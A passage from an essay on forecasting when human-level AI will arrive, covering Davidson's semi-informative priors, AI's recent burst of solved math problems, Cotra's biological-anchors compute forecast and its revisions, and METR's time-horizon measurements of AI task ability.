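The value of k matters most, and AI's own history hardly helps to choose it. The chance of n failures in a row is (k − 1)/(k − 1 + n). For 70 years without AGI, that is 1.4% if k is 2, which is strong evidence against Laplace's version. But the chance is 59% if k is 100, 81% if it is 300 and 93% if it is 1,000. Forecasters who chose any of these larger values expected a long wait, so 70 years of failure shouldn't surprise them much. The evidence favours 1,000 over 100 by less than two to one, but the forecasts these two values give for the next twenty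 years differ by a factor of nearly six.

Davidson likewise concluded that the failures of AI research so far can't justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5%. An estimate that low would have to come mainly from a belief, formed before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

To choose k, he looked at other groups of ambitious projects, such as technologies that seem feasible and that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build, and inventions that transformed work and society. He asked what starting chance would be sensible for each group as a whole. This led him to favour a k between 100 and 1,000, and he thought anything below 50 or above 3,000 hard to defend. He admitted that his choice of groups and his judgement of how AGI relates to them were highly subjective.

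If k is 100, moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 raises the twenty-year figure only from 11% to 14%. The start date matters much more to someone who thinks success was likely soon after the start. One could argue that the serious attempt began in 2012, when neural networks trained on large amounts of data started to win contests, and that all earlier work was preparation. Combining that date with a one-in-ten chance of success in the first year gives 47% within twenty years, although that first-year chance is well above Davidson's range.

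Then there is the unit. A calendar year in which a few dozen people worked on AI counts the same in the table as one in which companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars. Davidson also tried counting a fixed percentage increase in the total amount of research done so far, or in the computing power used for the largest systems, as one attempt. His results for AGI by 2036 were:

| What counts as an attempt | Low starting chance | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
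|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in total research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The values in the lower rows are higher because Davidson expected research and computing power to grow quickly, so that many attempts would happen within a few years. If the number of researchers had stayed constant since 1956, ten more years would add about 14% to the total work done. If the total doubles every decade, the same ten years add 100%. Research effort is the right unit only if the thousandth researcher is as likely to find the missing idea as the tenth, which isn't obvious when most researchers are working on the same approach. François Chollet has complained that language models drew people away from other ideas. If he is right, recent years contain fewer independent attempts than one would expect from the number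 of researchers.

The simple formula also assumes that success comes eventually, since its result approaches 100% as m grows. Davidson added an initial chance, 10% in his central case, that AGI is impossible. With k at 100, seventy failures raise that chance to 16%, and including it lowers the chance of AGI within fifty years from 23% to 19%.

Davidson averaged over all these versions, using weights he acknowledged setting by intuition, and arrived at a probability of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other choices he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036 and 5% to 35% by 2100.

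Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the model as a series of trials that each succeed or fail, like tosses of a coin with unknown bias. A commenter on the version posted on the forum LessWrong called the method "useless" and replied that it made no sense to speak of a "first trial" for AGI, let alone its probability. Research certainly does differ from coin tosses, because people build on earlier results and learn from failures what to avoid.

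Davidson answered that the trials are a convenience. The same formulas follow from a spread of beliefs about how much total time or effort AGI will need, without assuming that each year is a separate trial. This deals with the commenter's point about the first trial, but the method has a more practical weakness: it ignores partial progress. At k = 300, the formula gave a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036 when Davidson wrote. Applied again in 2026, after six more years without AGI and with ten years left, it gives 2.6%. In those six years AI went from struggling with school arithmetic to proving famous theorems, but the formula gives the same result as if there had been no progress.

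Davidson intended the result as a starting point to be adjusted for other evidence, so this misuses his method rather than refuting it. The method would not have helped Wilbur Wright in 1901 either, since its base rates would have supported his view. George Cayley had drawn a fixed-wing aeroplane in 1799, so about 102 years of failure had passed by then. With k at 100, the formula gives a 20% chance of flight within fifty years and a 1% chance within two.

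### Thirty-two problems in six months

Open problems in mathematics used to be a good subject for base rates, because mathematicians state them exactly, everybody can see when one has been resolved, and the records go back a long way. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Thirty-two were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four.

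The old average was therefore below one solution a year, and the new pace is at least 70 times as fast. A cautious forecaster in the spring of 2026 who assumed that every year from then on would equal the best on record would have expected two solutions in six months. If solutions came independently at that rate, the chance of 32 or more in that time would be less than one in a trillion trillion.

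The Riemann hypothesis shows how the formula fails. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859, so by 2026 people had failed to prove it for 167 years. Laplace's rule, the optimistic version, gives a 0.6% chance of success in the following year. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November, working with internal versions of Claude. One proof would not discredit the method, since events with a 0.6% chance do happen. But the solution of thirty-two of the hundred problems in half a year does, because it shows that the process behind the old rate no longer determined how quickly problems were solved.

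A base rate for discoveries, like any other trend, needs checking to see whether the process behind it is still running. For more than thirty years the rate had depended on how many mathematicians there were, how long they took and how well they used one another's work. Then AI systems began solving the problems. The record of past solutions contained no sign of this change, although AI systems had given one elsewhere by winning gold in mid-2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. Even so, the results surprised people who knew the field. Tim Santens, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought one of that October's theorems "complete science fiction".

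The rate also depends on which list of problems is used. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, many of them obscure, and a website keeps track of them. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, though some had been solved years earlier without anyone noticing. That is five or six a month, compared with less than one a year for the most-discussed problems. There is therefore no single rate at which people solve open problems, or at which they invent new AI techniques.

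*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI put about 4,000 major open problems to a model and, on October 6, 2026, released results on 372 of them. The model solved 63% of those in full and special cases of another 27%, so it completely solved about 6% of the original 4,000. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, single cases that show a general claim to be false, so the model was mostly proving general statements.

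Here a forecaster can count attempts as well as successes, and so can roughly estimate how many of another 4,000 similar problems the model would solve. As Popper and MacIntyre's argument implies, the forecaster still can't predict what the proofs will contain. But a company can now buy more attempts whenever it wants more solutions, and a discovery process with a known success rate and price is close to what Armstrong and Sotala called "grind."

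The rate is still shaky. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, presumably on a different set of problems. Tao (2026) warned in September that AI was using up good open problems like a non-renewable resource. Anyone can invent new questions, such as the value of a very distant digit of pi, but most of them teach nobody anything. At the pace of the last six months, AI would solve the other 68 of the top 100 problems in about thirteen months, though that is unlikely if it solved the easier ones first.

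Whether these proofs needed radically new ideas is a matter of opinion so far. Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his own in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick is to replace a geometric shape with an object from another branch of mathematics. These solutions are closer to Verne's flying machine than to the wheel, because the model combined existing ideas in a way nobody had tried. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, was more impressed by the novelty and wrote of "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers. He knew of no direct practical use for any of the results but expected some uses once mathematicians understood them.

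If Sauer's case is typical, short timelines are more plausible, since the missing techniques for AI may also be combinations of things people already know. But a missing technique, unlike an open problem, has no exact statement to prove. A proposed way for machines to learn from few examples can be tested only by building and training a system and seeing how well it does, which may take months and a lot of money at full size. The burst in mathematics shows that a rate of discovery can rise very suddenly, but not that the rate for AI techniques has risen nearly as much.

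### If AI joins the search

AI already does a growing share of AI research. To see what that could do to a base rate, count research done instead of years passed. Suppose k is 100, as before, but each calendar year from now on contains as much useful searching as s average years since 1956. Then m years count as s × m attempts:

chance within m years = s × m / (k − 1 + n + s × m)

At the old pace (s = 1), the chance of success within twenty years is 11%. It rises to 19% if research goes twice as fast, 37% at five times the pace and 54% at ten times. With k at 1,000, a tenfold speed-up gives only 16%, so someone who thinks the missing ideas are very deep can accept the speed-up and still expect a long wait.

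These numbers hold only if AI speeds up the part of the work that matters, which Ted Sanders doubted. If only long, expensive experiments can reveal the missing technique, s may stay close to 1 for that step however fast the programming goes. Ten copies of a model may also produce the same ideas. Davidson, who now works at the research organisation Forethought, has argued that data will be an obstacle of this sort. His Forethought page, *Tom Davidson*, lists a 2026 article titled "Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion (but they will slow it down)".

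Speeding up the search for a new method would not make its discovery easier to predict. MacIntyre imagined computers that could reason, compete and make decisions as people do, and he concluded that they would be as unable as we are to predict their own radical discoveries. An AI that could specify exactly which technique it would find next year would already have found it. Its developers could still measure how often it finds smaller techniques, as OpenAI's 4,000 problems gave a rate for proofs. They could give it many research questions whose answers they can check, record how often it succeeds and at what cost, and repeat the exercise with harder questions. A forecaster who assumes that research will become ten times faster should be able to cite a success rate measured in this way.

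## Test forecasts built on computing power

A forecaster can assume that known methods would produce human-level AI given enough computation. The date then depends on when somebody can afford that much computation, and the forecaster doesn't have to predict when a new method will be discovered. Forecasts of this kind try harder than any others to derive the date by extrapolation, and some are now old enough to check.

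The roboticist Hans Moravec published an early forecast based on computing power in 1988. Moravec estimated how much computing the retina does, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and got about 10^13 operations a second. Based on the trend in computer speeds, Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that figure by about 2010, and so expected human-level AI around then. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, as Yudkowsky (2021) notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, but human-level AI did not arrive then. Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) used a brain estimate a thousand times higher and gave 2029 as the date.

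A computer as fast as the brain would still need a program. Producing one with neural networks requires training, which takes far more computation than running the finished model.

### Six ways to measure a brain

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This target differs from HLMI because it is defined by its effects, although Cotra assumed it would take a model roughly as capable as a person.

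Cotra's main estimate starts with the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Each passes on a signal about once a second, which suggests around 10^15 operations a second. Human designs are often less efficient than natural ones, so Cotra allowed the model ten times as many. Existing networks have a fairly steady ratio between operations and parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. That ratio implied about 3 × 10^14 parameters, well over a thousand times as many as GPT-3 had. Bigger models need more examples to learn from, and scaling laws suggested about 10^13 of them. The cost of training is then:

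total operations = (operations per second) × (seconds per example) × (number of examples)

Cotra called the middle term the effective horizon length, meaning the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. It may be a second for predicting the next word of a text, but could be years for running a company. The other two terms multiply to 10^29. Cotra's full calculation used ranges instead of single figures and came out nearer 10^30 operations for each second of horizon. Cotra called the horizon length the biggest source of uncertainty, considered every value from one second to 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) plausible, and split that range into three anchors.

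Another of Cotra's anchors bases the computation needed for training on what a brain does in its first 32 years. At 10^15 operations a second, that comes to 10^24 operations, only ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft, at a cost of about $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some company would probably have succeeded already. AI also learned far less efficiently than people, since GPT-3 had needed about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading. Cotra therefore raised this estimate about a thousandfold and ruled out amounts that developers had already tried.

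The estimate at the other extreme counts the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons evolved. Cotra assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that each did as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm whose neurons do about 10^4 operations a second. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 operations. Treating every animal as a nematode is more reasonable than it sounds, because by these estimates the world's nematodes do slightly more computing than all its people.

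The genome anchor assumes a model that runs at the brain's speed but has only as many parameters as human DNA has bytes, about 750 million, with feedback that takes years. Cotra was sceptical, partly because mice have about as much DNA as people. By the anchor's logic, a mouse-sized model that could quickly learn unfamiliar video games should have cost only about $2 million to train, but nobody had managed to train one.

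The table gives Cotra's weights, with medians from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*.

| Anchor | Median operations, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, feedback within minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback over weeks to decades | 10^37 | 15% |
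| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | Not estimated | 10% |

Added from the top, the weights reach 50% halfway through the fourth row, so the middle estimate is roughly 3 × 10^34 operations. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, so training the model would have cost $300 quadrillion, several thousand times the world's annual output.

### From a quantity to a date

Cotra then estimated how quickly this cost would become affordable. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years. The largest sum spent on one training run would jump from a few million dollars to $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. After 2025, these assumptions give yearly growth of:

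1.32 (cheaper computation) × 1.41 (more spending) × 1.32 (better algorithms) ≈ 2.5

Cotra's forecast depends on growth in effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how much more efficiently new methods use it. It gave a 10% chance that someone could afford a transformative model by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra thought the reasons to expect transformative AI earlier or later than this roughly cancelled out, and rounded the median to 2050. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, which announced the draft, Cotra described its numbers as "very much in flux". *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that other inputs Cotra found defensible changed the chance by 2036 from 18% to anything between 2% and 45%.

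Cotra extrapolated the growth rates from measurements of prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency, then adjusted them by judgement. People could say roughly what drove each of these trends. The estimate of how much computation is needed depends on judgement at every step. To put the target in the same unit as the measurement, Cotra converted "transformative AI" into operations, which meant judging that a synapse's signal counts as about one operation, that AI needs ten times the brain's speed, how long the horizon is, and how much weight each anchor deserves. The most important judgement is that training with known methods would work at all, given enough computation. Cotra put the probability at about 80% that 2020 methods would succeed with no more computation than the long-horizon anchor requires, and thought someone else could defend a figure near one in three.

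A simplified version, which reuses the formula for growth in training compute, shows how much each part matters:

years needed = log(required / available) / log(yearly growth)

The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10^23 operations, so the gap was between eleven and twelve orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Taking it as twelve:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date, counting from 2020 |
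|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 times | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |

Cotra's own calculation used a range of requirements instead of one number, included the early jump in spending, and made each trend level off as it approached a ceiling. The close match between the top row and the report's median is therefore partly luck.

The formula also shows why faster growth makes the choice of anchor less important. If the requirement is a thousand times too low, correcting it delays the forecast date by seven and a half years at the slowest growth rate in the table, but by less than three at the fastest. An error in the growth rate lengthens or shortens the whole wait proportionally.

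A user of the model can miss this by changing several inputs at once. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander substituted numbers he preferred, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He sped up algorithmic progress and gave the lifetime anchor more weight, which made the forecast earlier, but he also slowed the fall in prices and cut the spending limit by nine-tenths, which made it later.

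### What the forecast got wrong

By 2022 Cotra's median had moved to 2040, and by early 2026 most forecasts that Alexander considered current fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) looked for the error in the original forecast.

The report's spending forecast, which had looked like its boldest, was fairly accurate. Cotra had expected a $1 billion training run in 2025. Epoch AI put the cost of training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released early that year, at about $400 million. An error of a factor of two or three is small for a quantity that had grown about a hundredfold in five years. The forecast for the price of computation was close too. Training computation grew somewhat faster than expected because training runs got longer, a trend Cotra had left out.

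The large error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed improvement of about 30% a year, but Epoch AI's data showed about 200%, which means a given amount of computation became three times as effective each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimated a similar rate, about 3.5 times a year, by comparing the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Using the threefold rate in the multiplication above, with nothing else changed, raises yearly growth from 2.5 times to 5.6 times and shortens the wait from thirty years to sixteen.

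Cotra had warned about this input: "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." The estimate came mainly from a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had fallen 44-fold in seven years, an efficiency gain of about 72% a year. Cotra then lowered the rate, on the reasonable grounds that researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad ability nobody has yet produced. But even the unadjusted figure would have been much too low. Researchers had already made the easy improvements in image recognition, while there was plenty left to improve in the most advanced models.

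Alexander says that Cotra expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year and that it actually grew by a factor of 10.7. The 10.7 is the product of 3.6 for physical computation and 3.0 for algorithms, so 3.6 is both Cotra's forecast for effective compute and the actual growth in physical computation alone. Alexander's comparison probably understates the error, because Cotra's assumptions after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5, the same figure a separate review gives for a later model of the same kind.

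### Davidson's model and a second correction

The later model, which Tom Davidson published in 2023, tracks the share of economic tasks that AI can do as effective compute grows. In the central case, going from 1% to 20% of tasks takes a hundredfold increase in effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes a further ten-thousandfold increase. AI that can do part of the research speeds up the rest, and investors spend more when they see it working. Davidson expected going from 20% to 100% to take about three years, according to Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. With the model's original settings, full automation came in about 2040.

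In *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), John Crox used newer data to update the model in two ways. First, he used Epoch AI's measurements, which he summarised as growth of about twelve times a year. Second, he lowered the computation needed for full automation from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32, measured with 2022 algorithms. To get the lower figure, he judged that the systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, then added the increase in computation that Davidson thought the remaining tasks would require.

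| Change to the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox also sketched cautious and aggressive scenarios, and settled on about 2030 overall.

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but by Crox's account, measured growth explains only about half of the revision. The other half depends on the 2.5% figure, which Crox admitted was "hard to ground empirically". If the right figure was 1%, and the harder tasks are further off than Davidson thought, the requirement rises to 10^35. Crox's cautious scenario combined this higher requirement with a severe slowdown in growth and put full automation around 2036.

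In the aggressive scenario, AI would be able to do every task by the end of 2026, which looked far out of reach in early December. In the central scenario, AI would handle at least a fifth of AI research tasks by the same date. That is believable because models already do most of the programming at leading AI companies, but there is no agreed way to convert that into a percentage of research.

### Is the brain the right comparison?

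Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the method would fail even with corrected inputs. In his account, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. Of these, only the available computing power can be read off a graph. He illustrated the problem with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing today's minimum.

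He also saw no reason for a machine to need as many operations as a brain. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things at once. A fast chip could do some of them one after another in far fewer steps. Someone who understood intelligence well could therefore build it with much less computing power, and Yudkowsky expected new methods to make the anchors irrelevant long before 2050. Alexander compared forecasting from the anchors to a Victorian noticing that the Moon travels through space and predicting that space travel will begin when ships grow as big as the Moon.

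Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms of the report, but argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the report was meant to set limits. He reasoned that training one enormous model is a crude way to get AI, so the date when it becomes affordable is roughly the latest date AI would arrive, and a cleverer method would only make AI arrive sooner. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he also argued that the failure of older brain-based forecasts didn't do much to undermine this one.

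That reply holds if known methods would eventually work. If they wouldn't, a developer could spend the money and still not get a transformative model, so the calculation sets no latest date. Cotra allowed for this by giving a 10% probability to requirements beyond all the anchors and assuming that, in that case, such a model would not arrive this century. Anyone who thinks, as Yann LeCun does, that language models lack something essential should give that possibility far more than 10%.

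Events since 2020 have favoured Cotra on method and Yudkowsky on timing. More computation has kept producing better models, so these forecasts have evidence behind them that the Victorian's theory of ships never had. Alexander counts only one sharp change in the trends since the report, around 2024, when models began to use extra computation to reason before answering. He doesn't consider that the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind. But Yudkowsky had argued that the date would be earlier than Cotra's however human-level AI came about, and most forecasters now agree.

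The anchors remain largely untested, because nobody has yet built the kind of AI whose computing needs they estimate. If effective compute has kept growing 10.7 times a year, it is now about 10^29 operations in Cotra's terms. That is already past the median of the lifetime anchor, the lowest of the anchors, but several hundred times short of the next one. AI has not yet had an effect like the Industrial Revolution's, which is mild evidence against the lifetime anchor.

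The horizon is harder to test than Alexander suggests. Cotra's horizon is the length of experience a model needs for each lesson in training, not the length of the job it can do afterwards. Alexander relies on job length when he treats the anchor with the fastest feedback as ruled out, because AI can already do jobs that take people hours and has still not become AGI. Models that learned largely by predicting the next word now do a day's programming, which suggests that quick feedback can achieve more than its 20% weight implied, at least where computers can check the work.

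Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses scaling laws instead of comparisons with the brain to set a limit on the computation required. This makes more of the forecast depend on measurements, but someone still has to judge how small a model's errors must be before it can do human work.

### Which inputs decide the answer?

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected instead that the 169-page report rests mostly on one assumption, that computers will keep getting cheaper indefinitely. If they do, the blogger argued, there will eventually be enough computation for anything, even rerunning evolution, so the conclusion follows from Moore's law and the anchors add little.

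Alexander replied that every forecast assumes some background conditions, and that working out when a trend will reach a target is still useful. A trend that must continue for thirty years to reach the target supports a later date than one that must continue for ten. Cheaper hardware has also mattered less than Nostalgebraist supposed, since most of the growth has come from spending and algorithms.

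Nostalgebraist also mentioned in passing that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image classifiers. That forecast had the largest measurable error. The general complaint that a long and careful model can depend on one or two hastily chosen numbers has therefore held up better than the example used to support it. Crox's revision suggests that these numbers are the rate of algorithmic progress and the amount of computation required, and that data can correct only the rate.

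Formally testing each input might have revealed the problem earlier. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the report used single fixed values for algorithmic progress and the fall in prices, which made its forecast too confident. Cotra had worked hard on the uncertainty about brains, which covers seventeen orders of magnitude, and much less on a growth rate, where any error compounds every year. As a result, the report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones that many forecasters now think most likely.

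### When the growth has to slow

Tenfold annual growth can't continue for long. Crox estimates that spending on computation for leading models grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that rate continued from GPT-4.5's $400 million, one training run would cost more than the world's annual output before 2040. Spending would reach Cotra's ceiling of 1% of the largest economy in the early 2030s.

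Crox expects the current pace to last until about 2030. After that, each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for training and about as much again to serve customers. Investors would probably fund this only if AGI looked very close.

Physical limits come at about the same time. Crox estimates that electricity will limit a single training run to about 10^29 physical operations, chip production and data to about 10^30, and the speed of communication inside data centres to about 10^31. Training GPT-4 took about 3 × 10^25. If physical computation kept growing 4.5 times a year from GPT-4's release in 2023, training runs would reach these limits in about 2028, 2030 and 2031. Crox thinks they will reach most of them a little later, because growth will already have slowed. These estimates are rough. Companies can raise some of the limits by building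 power stations and chip factories, but that takes years.

Suppose, then, that effective compute grows 10.7 times a year until 2030 and only 1.8 times a year afterwards. The slower rate assumes that hardware improves by 35% a year, spending rises 3% with the economy, and algorithms improve at the 30% Cotra originally expected. The cost of a mistake about the requirement changes completely:

| Gap in 2020, in orders of magnitude | If fast growth continues | If it slows in 2030 |
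|---|---|---|
| 12 (near Cotra's middle estimate) | 2032 | 2037 |
| 15 | 2035 | 2048 |
| 18 (the evolution anchor) | 2037 | 2060 |

With fast growth, all of Cotra's anchors fall within about the next eleven years. With the slowdown, a thousandfold error in the requirement shifts the forecast by more than a decade. The slower rate may be too pessimistic, because AI that does much of the research could keep algorithms improving quickly. In Crox's version of Davidson's model, algorithmic efficiency rises more than a millionfold in the two years around full automation. The slower rate could also be too optimistic if algorithmic progress depends on large experiments that companies can no longer afford to enlarge.

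A forecast based on computing power should therefore put an unusually large share of its probability on the years before growth slows and spread the rest thinly over the decades after. Extending today's growth can't produce a date fifty or a hundred years away, because growth will have either reached the target or stopped long before then. On the slowdown assumptions above, a median of 2076 would imply a requirement of about 10^45 operations, ten thousand times Cotra's figure for all of animal evolution. Few people who expect human-level AI that late believe the requirement is that large. Most of them think more computation won't supply what is missing, and a forecast of computing power can't show whether they are right.

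## Test forecasts built on measured ability

Forecasters who distrust estimates of how much computation human-level AI needs can instead measure what AI can already do and project that forward. The best-known measure is an AI's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

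### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives AI agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. It then defines the length of each of these tasks as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years' experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI.

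The AI attempts each task six times. It succeeds less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline, which can be written:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the chance is 80%, or h / 4^(1/b). If b were 1, an AI with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of two hours.

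The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI has an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

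### How fast the horizon grows

The horizon of the leading models has doubled every 196 days, or about six and a half months, since 2019, according to METR (2026). METR's first estimate was seven months. Since 2024, the doubling time has been about four months. Doubling every seven months means roughly threefold growth a year, while doubling every four months means eightfold growth.

*METR Time Horizons*, which put the recent pace nearer tenfold a year, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because AI companies can't keep rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning once it takes up a large share of their computing power. No slowdown was visible by November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the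 horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. That rate roughly matches the rise from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 to 40 hours fifteen months later, which is just over four doublings.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 but leave the growth rate unchanged. If horizons double every four months, that would move the forecast date by only about five months. An error that grows with task length would be worse, because it would also distort the growth rate. For example, if METR's fastest workers happened to do the hardest tasks, those tasks would look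 shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found another distortion. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take thirty. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but it can't explain the recent pace, because the leading models' horizons were already above that range by August 2025.

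### What METR does now that models outrun its tasks

By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its suite had only 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and only five of those had human timings. When a model solves nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls, so small choices in the analysis affect the result more. METR (2026) found that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

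In June, METR (2026) tried to find the limit of Claude Mythos 5's abilities by running it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but could not. METR judged that the model was roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic. For Claude Mythos 5.2 that autumn, METR (2026) relied mainly on one task (training a small language model as efficiently as possible), a questionnaire, and an interview with an Anthropic researcher.

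Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a larger revision of the task suite in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It added more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than any in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The human times for the longest tasks are now estimates, so the unit of measurement depends partly on judgement for the tasks that matter most to forecasts.

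METR is also trying a measure that doesn't need ever longer tasks. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to speed up a program for training models. METR randomly assigned them to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. Giving everyone an AI avoided a problem that has spoiled other studies, in which people refused to take part because they disliked working without one. But the experiment covered only one task, and its result was easy to measure.

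### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and its human workers are new to the code. Its week-long tasks are ones that a new employee or freelancer could do in a week. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time, so an AI with a one-week horizon can't necessarily do an experienced programmer's week of work. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests checked it. METR reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

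Newer models still have this problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam estimated each model's METR horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data on its own research work, and 41 times as long as in Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam compared estimates with company data that was collected differently.

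If ability at real work lagged METR's trend by a constant factor of 33, a forecast based on that trend would be about five doublings too early, or twenty months at the recent pace. That would hardly matter for a forecast of 2050. But Naam found that the gap widened between June and October 2026. If it keeps widening, ability at real work is growing more slowly than METR's trend, and adding a fixed delay won't correct the forecast.

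The forecaster must also decide which horizon counts as the target. Starting from one working week in November 2026, the trend gives these dates:

| Target for the 50% horizon | Doublings needed | If each takes 3.6 months | If each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month's work | 2.1 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| One year's work | 5.6 | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| Three years' work | 7.2 | Early 2029 | Early 2031 |
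| A 40-year career | 11.0 | Early 2030 | Spring 2033 |

The arithmetic is extrapolation, but METR's data don't show which row, if any, is human-level AI. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project set his requirement for Automated Coder by judgement, both originally and when he revised it. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, he had required an 80% horizon of three years, and reduced that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. At a four-month doubling time, this brings the date forward by about six months.

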